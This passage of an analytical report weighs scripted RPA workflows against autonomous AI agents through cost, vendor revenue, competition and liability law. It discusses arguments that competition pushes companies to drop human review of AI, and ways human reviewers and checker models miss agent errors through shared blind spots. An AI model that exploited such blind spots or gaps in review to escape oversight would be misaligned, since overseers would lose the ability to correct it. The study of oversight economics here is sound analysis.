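Few companies got as far as these two. Successive surveys by the consultancy Deloitte in the late 2010s found that 3% and then 4% of organizations had scaled RPA, which Deloitte defined as having 50 or more robots. The respondents were several hundred organizations that had chosen to answer, so they may not represent companies in general. The threshold also measures size rather than success, since a company with a dozen robots on its busiest processes may have automated everything worth automating. O2's first 20 robots would have fallen short of 50, and the utility, which licensed 10 robots in 2008, had only 85 by 2012.

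The consultancy EY reported in 2016 that it had seen 30 to 50% of initial RPA projects fail. The figure came from EY's own experience and isn't a measured failure rate. EY didn't blame the technology, but it sold advice on running such projects, so it had an interest in blaming how companies ran them. The research firm HFS also reported dissatisfaction among buyers, but buyers could be dissatisfied because their robots kept breaking or because salespeople had promised too much.

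The implications of these failures for agents depend on their causes. Some companies picked the wrong work for robots. In one pilot, the utility tried to use robots to produce management reports, but the team soon realized that better tools existed. The utility could fix this mistake by choosing different software, without using an agent. But where a company gave robots work that required judgment, an agent might have succeeded.

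Other problems came from management and infrastructure. The utility's first attempt, in the mid-2000s, used a handful of robots in one small division and fizzled out. An executive at an RPA provider told Lacity and colleagues that programs stayed small when middle managers with little influence ran them. At O2, the robots at first worked two to three times more slowly than people, and fixing the servers took about 16 weeks. When the number of robots later quadrupled, the machine that coordinated them failed. Agents would have run into similar problems, since they also need computing capacity, logins and somebody with the authority to approve them.

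Upkeep is the part of the record most relevant to the choice between scripts and agents, but it has the least data. Neither case study reports how many hours went into repairs, but the size of the utility's teams gives a rough upper limit. Its central RPA team had nine people, and three other business units had teams of two to four, for a total of 15 to 21 people. The robots did the work of about 600. Even if everyone on these teams had done only repairs, upkeep would have taken at most 3.5% of the labor that the robots replaced, not counting help from the IT department and the vendor.

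The utility had chosen processes in stable programs, and upkeep probably matters more for smaller jobs. On a call with investors in May 2026, UiPath, one of the largest RPA vendors, described a telecommunications company that had automated nearly 2,000 processes and saved more than $30 million a year, or about $15,000 per process. If that figure excludes repairs, and each repair takes a developer two days at $750 a day, ten repairs a year would cancel the saving on an average process. Daniel Dines, UiPath's founder and chief executive, said on the call that changes in the underlying systems can raise maintenance costs over time, and that nearly every customer had a backlog of automations it couldn't build and maintain fast enough. UiPath sells a remedy for this backlog, but it has little reason to exaggerate how much upkeep its own robots need.

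### What UiPath's revenue shows

UiPath put its agents on general sale in May 2025, alongside its robots. If agents were quickly replacing scripts, UiPath should be among the first companies to suffer. Wheatley (2026), in *UiPath beats on revenue but its stock tanks after-hours*, reported in September that the shares had risen only 12% since January, amid investors' concern that AI models would take some of UiPath's customers.

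UiPath's sales don't show this so far. *UiPath ARR to pass $2B as AI needs ‘exactness, governance, and trust’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its continuing contracts, reached $1.998 billion at the end of October 2026, 12% more than a year earlier. Existing customers were spending 8% more.

Agents bring in a small but unclear share of UiPath's recurring revenue. On UiPath's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held in March, Dines said that AI products brought in nearly $200 million of the $1.853 billion in annual recurring revenue at the time, or about 11%. The figure covers agents, software that extracts information from documents, and Maestro, which coordinates agents, robots and people. When an analyst asked for a breakdown, the executives declined to give one, saying only that document processing made up a good portion and agents a significant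 one. Agents alone therefore accounted for less than 11%. Even if AI products had produced all the growth between January and October, and nothing else had shrunk, they would make up about 17% of the October total.

AI products may account for much more of the growth. UiPath's annual recurring revenue rose by roughly $180 million in the year to January 2026. If AI products had brought in nothing a year earlier, they would account for all of the increase, and revenue from everything else would have fallen slightly. If they had already brought in $100 million, revenue from everything else would have grown by about 5%. UiPath says that its core business of robots that run without supervision is still growing. That is plausible, because the company had been selling document processing for two and a half to three years, so its AI revenue a year earlier was well above zero. But the published totals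 fit anything from a slight decline to healthy growth in non-AI revenue.

UiPath also reported that, among customers paying more than $100,000 a year, those with AI products spend nearly three times as much as those without. This doesn't mean that agents caused the higher spending, because large customers tend to buy more of everything. Of the customers paying more than $1 million, 90% use the AI products, compared with about 60% of those paying more than $100,000.

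Dines also said in March that UiPath was not seeing agents replace deterministic robots in production. The telecommunications company's plans fit that statement, with more than 200 further deterministic automations in preparation and just over 20 uses of agents. But these are counts of projects, and one agent could do more valuable work than ten scripts.

### Do agents displace brittle scripts?

O2 replaced clerks with robots because the robots were cheaper, even though the clerks were far more flexible. The clerks could find a button that had moved, and they would probably have noticed a customer who ordered the same phone three times. The brittleness of scripts is therefore not enough to make companies replace them with agents. An agent also has to cost less, including its errors and any human review, than the script and its repairs.

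The argument also assumes that people will keep repairing the scripts, but coding agents can now write and change them. UiPath told investors in September 2026 that coding agents had, in initial results, reduced its own engineers' effort on customer projects by nearly 60%. In May it had described an electronics company that built an automation in three hours instead of four weeks. One of Canada's largest financial companies intends to use coding agents to move all its automation to UiPath, partly to lower maintenance costs.

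The vendor chose these examples, and they mostly concern building scripts rather than maintaining them. But a coding agent that can write the component for a billing screen can presumably also fix it when the screen changes. In the invented invoice example, cutting the workflow's yearly cost by 60% would lower the volume at which it beats the fully reviewed agent with a 2% error rate from about 71,000 invoices a year to about 14,000. Better AI can therefore make fixed workflows more competitive by reducing the maintenance costs that were expected to end their use.

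Agents still have an advantage in low-volume work on programs that change often, because scripts break when the programs change, and even a cheap repair costs more than the script saves. O2 left its smallest processes to people, so an agent handling them wouldn't have to compete with an existing robot, as it would in SIM swaps.

### Do buyers pay for predictability?

RPA's survival is weaker evidence than it seems that companies value predictability. O2 chose between robots and its IT department's software based on cost and who could do the work. Both options were deterministic, so the choice is not evidence of how much O2 would have paid for predictable steps.

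Continued revenue has other explanations. A company with 2,000 working automations would have to spend a great deal to replace them, even if it would choose agents if it were starting from scratch. Contracts can run for years, as the utility's license for 300 robots did. UiPath's agents had been on general sale for only about 18 months by the end of October 2026, and its revenue includes them.

There is some direct evidence that buyers care about control. UiPath says that an American credit union chose it because few other products met the credit union's security and governance requirements. A European carmaker chose Maestro for its error handling and support for human review. But the carmaker was buying the foundation for a program of AI agents, so it evidently wanted agents with controls around them rather than workflows with every step fixed in advance.

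On the September call, Dines argued for scripts on the grounds that AI is probabilistic and potentially expensive at scale, while many steps need the same result every time at the lowest possible cost. UiPath's sales can't show whether predictability or price matters more to customers. Cheaper models would weaken the case for scripts if customers care mainly about price, but would make little difference if they care mainly about predictability.

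A fall in UiPath's revenue would be just as hard to interpret. A company could have a coding agent write its scripts, run them on its own servers and cancel its RPA licenses. UiPath would lose a customer even though the work stayed in a fixed workflow. A better measure would be how many working robots companies retire and what takes over their work. The closest evidence available is UiPath's statement that agents aren't replacing robots, but the company's share price depends on whether that's true.

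### What RPA could not test

RPA's history can't show how well software handles unforeseen cases, because the robots never attempted them. They passed such cases to staff or, as with the duplicate iPhones, treated them as ordinary. In 2015 the utility said it next wanted robots to interpret text messages and emails. Language models can do that, so RPA's limits with free text and unclear rules don't carry over to agents.

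This also suggests that agents will compete first for the work people still do, rather than for the robots' work. In the meter-reading example, the obvious job for an agent is handling the exceptions that still go to the remaining 10 to 12 people. If an agent took over those cases at a lower cost, the robots would stay and the fixed workflow would become cheaper overall. The company might later ask why it still needs the robots, but it would then be comparing an agent with a cheaper workflow than the one it started with.

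Interpreting a document doesn't require an agent either. UiPath is automating about 700,000 invoices a year for a large manufacturer, and in a trial its software processed documents with 96% accuracy. As with the refund emails, a model can read the invoices and rules can handle the rest. But if the 96% refers to whole invoices, about 28,000 a year would contain a mistake. A company has to find scattered misreadings case by case, whereas O2 could prevent further duplicate iPhones by adding one rule.

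## The argument that competition favors autonomous agents

O2 and the utility chose robots by comparing the costs of automating their own work. The best-known argument for agents is based instead on what a company's rivals do. Suppose two online shops use the same refund agent, but only one pays clerks to approve every refund. The other answers customers sooner and at lower cost. If the agent makes few enough mistakes, the shop with clerks has to drop them or lose business.

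The full argument has four premises. First, as models get faster and cheaper, human review becomes the slowest and most expensive part of the work. Second, one general agent can handle many rare tasks, none of which would justify the cost of writing its own script. Third, companies that remove review undercut those that keep it. Fourth, an agent improves whenever its model does, whereas someone has to rewrite a script to improve it.

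### Karnofsky's tools and Gwern's agents

The dispute goes back to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum repost of part of that critique, distinguishes tools from agents. Both calculate which action would best serve some purpose, but a tool shows the result to a person, while an agent carries the action out. Google Maps is a tool because it ranks routes and leaves the choice to the driver.

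Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool because practically all software could run that way and kept getting more capable as it did. He also accepted that developers might let a system skip particular review steps once those steps had proved reliable. When others objected that teams would build agents to get ahead of their rivals, he called this shortsighted greed and called for security measures to stop it. His reply gives a reason not to build agents, but it doesn't show that the teams building them would gain no advantage.

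In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen (2016) argued that competition would favor autonomous agents. The essay relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading system takes to decide, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed. The better the AI gets, the more a company gains by removing the person, even if the AI is worse in some other respect. The same limit applies to costs. In the invented invoice example, a free model would make the fully reviewed agent only 10% cheaper.

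Gwern also argues that people eventually become poor at checking a machine's work. In chess tournaments that allowed computer help, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. Chess suits machines unusually well, though, because its rules are complete and everyone agrees who won.

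Gwern also argues that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, since it can choose not to act. By the same logic, an agent could always match a script by following the script's steps. But an agent that decides 100,000 times to follow the usual procedure incurs a model fee each time, and it may occasionally decide wrongly. Gwern expects agents to win unless they are considerably worse, but concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop their adoption.

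Pressure to remove people can favor either fixed workflows or autonomous agents, since both can act without human approval. Gwern's case against human approval applies to tools in Karnofsky's sense, which leave the decision to act to a person, but not to a fixed workflow such as a script that pays refunds overnight. Gwern's example of software acting too fast for people to intervene is Knight Capital, a trading firm that suffered a disastrous loss in 2012 while running ordinary code, not a model choosing its own steps.

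### Drexler's services and Ngo's reply

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that customers value AI for the services it performs, such as translation or engineering design. A company that needs a new service could use AI to develop one, and would gain little from a single open-ended agent that taught itself everything. Drexler concluded that such agents offer "no compelling value". He was arguing against a self-improving general intelligence, and his services can include agents with bounded tasks. A refund agent that chooses its own steps therefore fits his forecast as well as a fixed script does.

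Drexler also expected strong pressure for efficiency to make systems narrower, because effort spent outside the task is wasted, but his point about supervision favors agents. If each unfamiliar situation requires human advice the first time it comes up, supervising one isolated agent might be intolerably expensive, but thousands of agents that share what they learn can split the cost. If a thousand companies use the same agent, a question that takes $15 of a clerk's time costs each company 1.5 cents. Companies can share the cost of questions with a common answer, such as how to read a carrier's tracking codes, but not of questions about each company's own refund policy.

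Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), replied that many complex tasks don't divide neatly into services. To write the reply, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it as he went. He thought that systems whose parts people had specified would lose to systems that learned to organize themselves. He also argued that many tasks draw on the same abilities, so combining those tasks in one system is more efficient. But he agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly all of them.

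Experience with language models has since supported part of each view. One model can translate, write code and read invoices, as Ngo's point about shared abilities suggests, but companies often give it a bounded role, as Drexler expected. Ngo's objection to dividing up tasks is weak for invoices, because accounting departments had divided that work into steps long before anyone automated it. It is stronger for a disputed refund, where the next useful question depends on the last answer.

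The two also disagreed about how far competition would go in replacing people. Drexler expected it to push companies to hand over fast, tactical decisions, such as financial trades. He argued that people usually have time to think about strategic decisions, and that an AI that can make an excellent decision can instead offer them several excellent options. Ngo answered that once a chief executive can't improve on the AI's advice, there is no reason to keep the chief executive. But the cost of keeping people depends on how many decisions they review. If a clerk's approval costs $4 per invoice, approving 100,000 invoices a year costs $400,000. Having an executive approve 20 large decisions costs very little by comparison, so a company has much less to gain from removing the executive than from removing the clerks.

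### The argument since 2025

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the competition argument to the whole economy. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage, and possibly to become uncompetitive. AI can be copied for the price of computing power, while human experts need years of training. Employing people also brings taxes and labor rules that don't apply to AI. And as people come to expect automation, they invest less in the skills it would replace. That would eventually weaken human review, since a company that stops training invoice clerks will later have fewer people who can recognize a bad invoice.

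Kulveit and colleagues reason from general incentives and don't measure what happened to companies that kept or dropped oversight. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption of the scenarios. If agents' error rates stopped falling, many companies would still have good reason to pay for review.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time. As the gap between these costs widens, companies profit from deploying unchecked work, and others bear some of the harm. The difference would also explain why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code spread first, since people could judge the results in seconds. Catalini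 and colleagues expect the ability to verify and guarantee output to become a competitive advantage as output gets cheaper, so they don't conclude that every successful company will stop checking.

Mechanize's *The future of AI is already written* (2025) argues that agents capable of fully replacing workers are inevitable because they offer far more value than tools. Mechanize has an interest in that conclusion because its business is automating the economy. Drago's *Technocalvinism* (2025) rejects this determinism and argues that people can influence which technologies develop first. Even if Mechanize is right that somebody will build such agents, a company could still find it cheaper to process its invoices with a script.

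Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for the research organization RAND, estimates the economic stakes by simulating a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, and an "Agent World", where AI can replace them. Between 2025 and 2045, Agent World's economy grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average and ends up about 3.6 times as large. A minority of explosive runs raises the average considerably. The median advantage is 2.6 points, which would make Agent World's economy only about 1.7 times as large. The model also limits Tool World's growth by the growth of the human population and assumes that Agent World's AI is safe, which builds in much of the difference. The study doesn't compare agents with fixed workflows, which can also run without people.

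### Cheaper ways to review

A company can also check a sample of cases instead of all or none. In the invoice example, checking a random 1,000 of the 100,000 invoices would cost $4,000 a year, or 4 cents per invoice averaged over all 100,000. If reviewers catch 90% of the errors in the sample, they would find about 18 when the agent gets 2% of invoices wrong and four or five when it gets 0.5% wrong. That would give the company a rough idea of the agent's error rate, but it would barely reduce losses, because 99% of the errors would be in invoices nobody checked.

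Preventing losses requires checking the right cases. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends focusing human attention on consequential actions that are hard to reverse, cases with high uncertainty, and actions that affect outsiders. Suppose a fifth of the invoices contain 80% of the errors and the company can identify those invoices in advance. If it reviews only those, the agent with 2% errors costs $4.70 per invoice, compared with $6.10 under full review and $5.50 for the workflow. Targeted review weakens the claim that companies must abandon review to compete, but it makes the agent more competitive with the workflow.

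This approach fails when the dangerous cases look ordinary. In user studies of a computer-use agent, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed small but important errors when the display listed the agent's steps with summaries in between. Better displays may help. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people checked AI output more closely when doing so took less effort or the consequences of an error were more obvious. It also cautions that nearly all of its evidence on oversight predates agents that work on long tasks, and that reviewers can't check more just because agents produce more.

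A second model could do the checking instead. Suppose it costs 10 cents per invoice and catches 90% of the first model's errors. The agent with 2% errors would cost $2.20 per invoice with no human review. If the models share a blind spot that hides half the errors, and the checker catches 90% of the rest, the cost rises to $6.70, more than with human reviewers. Catalini and colleagues warn that shared blind spots would create false confidence. Drexler was more optimistic, because developers can build diverse systems that check and compete with one another. A company can plant errors to test whether its own agent and checker share blind spots. It can also use ordinary code for some checks, such as comparing a supplier's bank details with those on file, since code doesn't share the model's blind spots.

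Removing review may save less than it appears to. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched*, less supervision during a run means more work before and after it. Someone has to decide what the agent may do, keep evidence of what it did, repair unintended effects and handle disputes. A shop that replaces its refund clerks with an agent but hires people to deal with complaints saves less than the clerks' wages.

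### When dropping review pays

If a company bears its own losses, cutting useful review makes it less competitive. With the 2% agent, a rival that stopped reviewing would save $4 per invoice but lose another $9 to errors.

The result changes if customers or suppliers bear most of the loss. If the company pays only 20% of it, its own cost is $5.30 per invoice with review and $3.10 without, so dropping review lets it undercut rivals that keep review, even though total costs rise. In this example, the company gains by dropping review whenever it bears less than about 44% of the losses. How much it bears depends partly on liability law. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, contrasts aviation and self-driving cars with social media. Markets can reward safety in the first two because it is clear who caused the harm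 and who must pay.

When large losses are rare, careless companies can also gain a temporary advantage. Suppose dropping review saves $400,000 a year but creates a 10% annual chance of a $5 million loss. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, so review is worth its cost. Yet about 59% of companies that drop it will get through five years without the loss, and meanwhile they can charge less than careful rivals. A company with only $1 million in assets may have little reason to worry about the other $4 million of the loss, because it would go bankrupt first.

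Removing review steps as they prove unnecessary, as Karnofsky suggests, is a safer route. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) disputes that partial automation leads naturally to full automation, comparing partial automation to jumping halfway across a canyon. Invoice processing is probably an exception, because a company can measure the agent's error rate for each supplier and keep clerks on the difficult ones. The warning applies better to jobs where someone who has lost the skill through lack of practice must take over in an emergency.

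Customers may also pay more for predictable work. A bank that has to explain its decisions, for example, might choose a supplier that follows fixed steps. But this preference won't protect fixed workflows when customers can't tell how a supplier works. A shopper asking for a refund on a cracked kettle mostly sees whether the money arrives. The preference also won't protect fixed workflows when an agent is cheaper by more than predictability is worth to the customer.

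### Rare tasks and better models

A general agent has the clearest advantage when a company has many kinds of task that each come up rarely. A company might have 200 kinds of task that each come up 50 times a year. If a script for each kind costs $5,000 a year to build and maintain, each case costs $100. An agent that costs $50,000 a year to set up and handles all 200 kinds costs $5 per case, before model fees, review and errors. If each kind also needs $1,000 a year of instructions and testing, the agent's cost rises to $25 per case, still far below the script's $100.

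Cheap scripts would eliminate this advantage. If coding agents brought the cost of a script down to $250 a year, its cost per case would match the agent's $5, and the agent's figure leaves out its task-specific instructions and testing. That resembles Drexler's forecast of AI that develops narrow services on demand. Many tasks recur often enough to justify the cost of a script, as the incidents on Malik's platform did. The general agent keeps its advantage where tasks rarely recur or change so much between occurrences that the old script no longer fits.

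A better model can improve both fixed workflows and agents. If the refund workflow uses a model to label emails, a replacement model may label them more accurately without anyone changing the code. But the workflow still can't claim money from the carrier unless someone has written a step for that. An agent with access to the carrier's claims form might file the claim once its model is good enough. So better models favor agents most where a workflow lacks useful steps, and least where its main problem is misreading the input.

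Upgrading an agent to a new model also takes work. The new model may choose different steps in cases the old one handled well, so the company has to repeat its tests. The more freedom the agent has, the more cases those tests need to cover.

### How sellers' pricing affects the choice

Sellers influence which design companies buy. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a supplement to the 2025 AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI developers make their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Whether it makes business sense for a particular seller depends on how that seller charges.

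In an invented example, a customer-support department has 100,000 cases a year and 20 employees, who handle 5,000 each. A fixed workflow with a model step resolves 60,000 cases, which leaves work for eight employees. An agent resolves those and another 15,000, which leaves work for five. The workflow uses 3,000 tokens per case and the agent uses 30,000, both within Malik's ranges, and the assumed price is $10 per million tokens. The table shows the seller's yearly income under each design. The amounts per resolved case are what the seller keeps after paying for the model.

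| Seller's charge (invented prices) | Fixed workflow | Agent for every case | Workflow first, agent for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 a month per remaining employee | $9,600 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| $10 per million tokens | $3,000 | $30,000 | $15,000 |
| $1 per resolved case | $57,000 | $45,000 | $60,000 |
| $3 per resolved case | $177,000 | $195,000 | $210,000 |

A business-software vendor that charges per employee (per-seat pricing) loses income as automation reduces its customer's staff. In this example, it would have collected $24,000 before any automation. The vendor therefore has an incentive to sell assistants that help employees rather than replace them, or to change how it charges. A vendor such as UiPath, which sells both fixed workflows and autonomous agents, depends less on which design wins.

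In the same example, a model developer that charges by the token earns ten times as much when an agent handles every case as when the workflow does. However, customers can see their bills, and a developer that recommends needless model use may lose them to a rival. Developers also don't always recommend what sells the most tokens. Anthropic advises customers to use workflows for well-defined tasks, which reduces its token sales somewhat, at least in the short run.

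Vendors that charge per resolved case have the strongest reason to combine workflows and agents. At either price in the table, they earn most by trying the cheap workflow first and sending the agent only the cases it fails to resolve. But if the contract counts a case as resolved when the customer stops writing, the vendor also profits from people who give up.

Charging for results lets sellers compete for wage budgets, which can be much larger than software budgets. If each employee in the example costs $50,000 a year, the department spends $1 million on wages and $24,000 on software. Catalini and colleagues call this shift from selling software to selling outcomes "software-as-labor". They expect a seller's value to depend increasingly on whether it can guarantee results and absorb rare, large losses. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2022) published an essay arguing that technologists,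 executives and policymakers already had too much incentive to automate work instead of helping people do it better.

Wage budgets give sellers a reason to automate more cases, but not necessarily to use an agent for all of them. In the example, the fixed workflow alone saves $600,000 in wages, and the additional cases the agent resolves save another $150,000. A vendor that had to choose a single design would make more profit with the agent only at prices above $1.80 per resolved case. Competition among vendors could push the price below that level even if customers were willing to pay more.

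## Who is liable when an automated system causes harm

Whether a company profits from dropping human review depends partly on how much of the resulting loss it has to pay, and liability law largely determines that share. Most of the main cases and statutes make errors more expensive for whoever deployed or sold the system, whether it was a fixed workflow or an autonomous agent. They give little support to the common expectation that liability law will favor fixed workflows because a court might be harder on a company that let software choose its own steps.

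### How the law divides a loss

Under negligence law, an injured person has to show that a company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused their loss. American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, under which a company should take a precaution if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. In the invented invoice example, skipping review looks careless if the agent gets 2% of invoices wrong and reasonable if it gets 0.5% wrong. A company would do the same calculation for itself, except that the court also counts other people's losses.

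Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes even if the maker took every sensible precaution, though the injured person must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A careful company can therefore avoid liability under negligence for the errors that still occur, but not always under strict liability.

Businesses then use contracts to shift the loss among themselves. Software vendors commonly cap what they owe a customer, often at about a year's fees. A cap binds only the parties that agreed to it, so an injured outsider can still sue.

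Suppose a retailer's refund system causes shoppers $250,000 in losses a year. The retailer pays a software vendor $60,000 a year, and the vendor buys model access from a developer that caps its own liability at $10,000. The table shows who ends up paying under four arrangements.

| Invented example, yearly loss of $250,000 | Retailer | Vendor | Model developer | Shoppers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, with the retailer careless in 60% of losses | $150,000 | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
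| Retailer liable for everything, no claim against the vendor | $250,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Retailer liable for everything, vendor and developer reimburse up to their caps | $190,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Vendor strictly liable, developer reimburses up to its cap | $0 | $240,000 | $10,000 | $0 |

The developer pays little in every row, even if its model made the mistakes. Prices partly offset these differences, since a vendor that expects to pay $240,000 a year will charge more. But no price includes the shoppers' uncompensated $100,000, so that loss gives no one a reason to improve the system.

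None of these arrangements depends on how the system chooses its steps, but they can change which design is cheaper. If the company in the invoice example bears 20% of the losses from errors, the fixed workflow costs $5.10 per invoice and the unreviewed agent with 2% errors costs $3.10. If the company bears all the losses, the workflow costs $5.50 and the agent costs at least $6.10 because it needs full review. The workflow is then cheaper because it makes fewer costly mistakes. An agent with 0.5% errors is cheaper than the workflow in both cases, at $1.60 and $3.60. Liability would penalize autonomy itself only if the company had to pay more for an agent's mistake than for the same mistake by a script.

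### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known chatbot case applies equally to fixed workflows and autonomous agents. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot said that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to a page that said the airline gave no such discount after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and later asked the airline for the difference.

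In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was as responsible for its answers as for any fixed page. He found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

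Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a script may well have produced the answer. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a legal commentary, describes the ruling as a small step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it doesn't rule out contractual defenses. Air Canada said its terms protected it but didn't submit them, so Rivers couldn't assess them. A company that submits a clear term might do better.

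The case also shows why a company may bear only a fraction of the cost of its errors. Moffatt waited 15 months for about C$650 in damages. If only one in twenty misled customers pursued such a claim, the company would pay about 5% of the losses, far below the roughly 44% at which review became worth its cost in the invoice example.

### Workday and the vendor's share

The company that deploys a system is the obvious defendant. *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether the vendor that supplied the software can also be liable. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a business-software company, in 2023, alleging that its screening tools had rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

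US discrimination law covers employers and their agents, meaning anyone an employer has entrusted with one of its functions. Judge Rita Lin ruled in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) that Workday could be such an agent because its customers had allegedly given it the job of rejecting or advancing applicants. Otherwise, she reasoned, companies could escape liability by delegating decisions to software. She dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally but let the claims about unequal effects proceed.

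Lin contrasted Workday's tools with a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't liable, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Vendors could read this as a reason to sell fixed workflows that only carry out the customer's rules. But the customer would still be liable for those rules, so the loss would move to the customer.

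A vendor can be liable even if its software is deterministic. Lin asked what function the employer had delegated, not how the software performed it. She relied on a 1982 appeals decision that held a benefits administrator liable for using mortality tables, a highly predictable method of calculation, that led to higher payments for men.

Workday's tools aren't autonomous agents either, if that means models that choose their own next step. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), one of them compares a résumé with a job posting, and each employer decides whether to switch it on. It is much like the refund workflow with a model step. The most closely watched American lawsuit over AI decisions is therefore mainly about a scoring step in an otherwise ordinary hiring process.

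The case hasn't gone to trial. In May 2025 the court provisionally let older applicants sue as a group, and more than 15,000 joined. In June 2026 Judge Lin let claims under California law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday is directly liable under that law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable for theirs. Law360's running record of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, shows that in July 2026 Lin refused Workday an immediate appeal against a ruling that applicants can bring age claims based on unequal effects.

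On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to reject wider classes that it says could include millions of people. It argues that employers make the decisions and that there is no evidence its tools scored most of the people who joined. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has found that the software discriminated, and Workday denies that it did.

Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that, according to court filings, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through Workday's software. If Workday had to pay $100 each for 1% of them, it would owe $1.1 billion. Sellers also quotes a lawyer who warns that employers are responsible for their vendors' mistakes, so suing the vendor does not release the employer from liability.

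### California's rule on blaming the AI

Since January 1, 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added this rule to the state's Civil Code. A company therefore cannot argue that its agent, not the company, caused the harm, even if nobody planned what the agent did.

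The section creates no new right to sue and leaves the other defenses in place. A company can still argue that its system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow. Even so, the technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, and the state's labor federation supported it, according to the state Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

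AB 316 thus removes a possible legal advantage for autonomous agents without adding a disadvantage. Companies could never defend themselves by arguing that a fixed refund script chose to act on its own, and now they can't make that argument about a refund agent either. Foreseeability may still affect liability differently for the two designs, though it's hard to say which it favors. A company can argue that it couldn't have predicted an agent's odd sequence of actions. The injured person can answer that an agent with access to payments will predictably misuse that access sooner or later, and that the company should have set a limit.

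Connecticut has a narrower rule. Since October 1, 2026, employers there can't use AI as a defense against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

### Strict liability for software in Europe

The European Union goes further, but only for some kinds of harm. The European Parliament and Council's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), extends strict liability to software, including AI. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The previous rules still apply to older products, so the first cases about agents may take years.

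Each member state has to write the directive into national law, and many were late. By August 2026, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted laws, and eight other countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, had published bills, according to the updated count in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025).

The directive protects people, not companies, against injury, psychological harm, property damage, and lost or corrupted data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a business selling an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable for harm to people but not for money they lose. It also notes that the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses from an AI agent. The directive therefore doesn't help a company that pays the wrong supplier or a shopper whose refund never arrives. Nor does it cover most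 of the office work in which agents compete with scripts.

Where the directive does apply, a court may presume a product was defective if a defect is likely and the case is so technical that the injured person can't reasonably prove one. This helps people harmed by an agent whose behavior is hard to reconstruct. A manufacturer with a clear audit trail can more easily rebut the presumption. Under the directive, manufacturers are also liable for defects that appear after the sale while the product is still under their control. This matters for vendors that keep replacing a product's underlying model, since each replacement can introduce a new defect.

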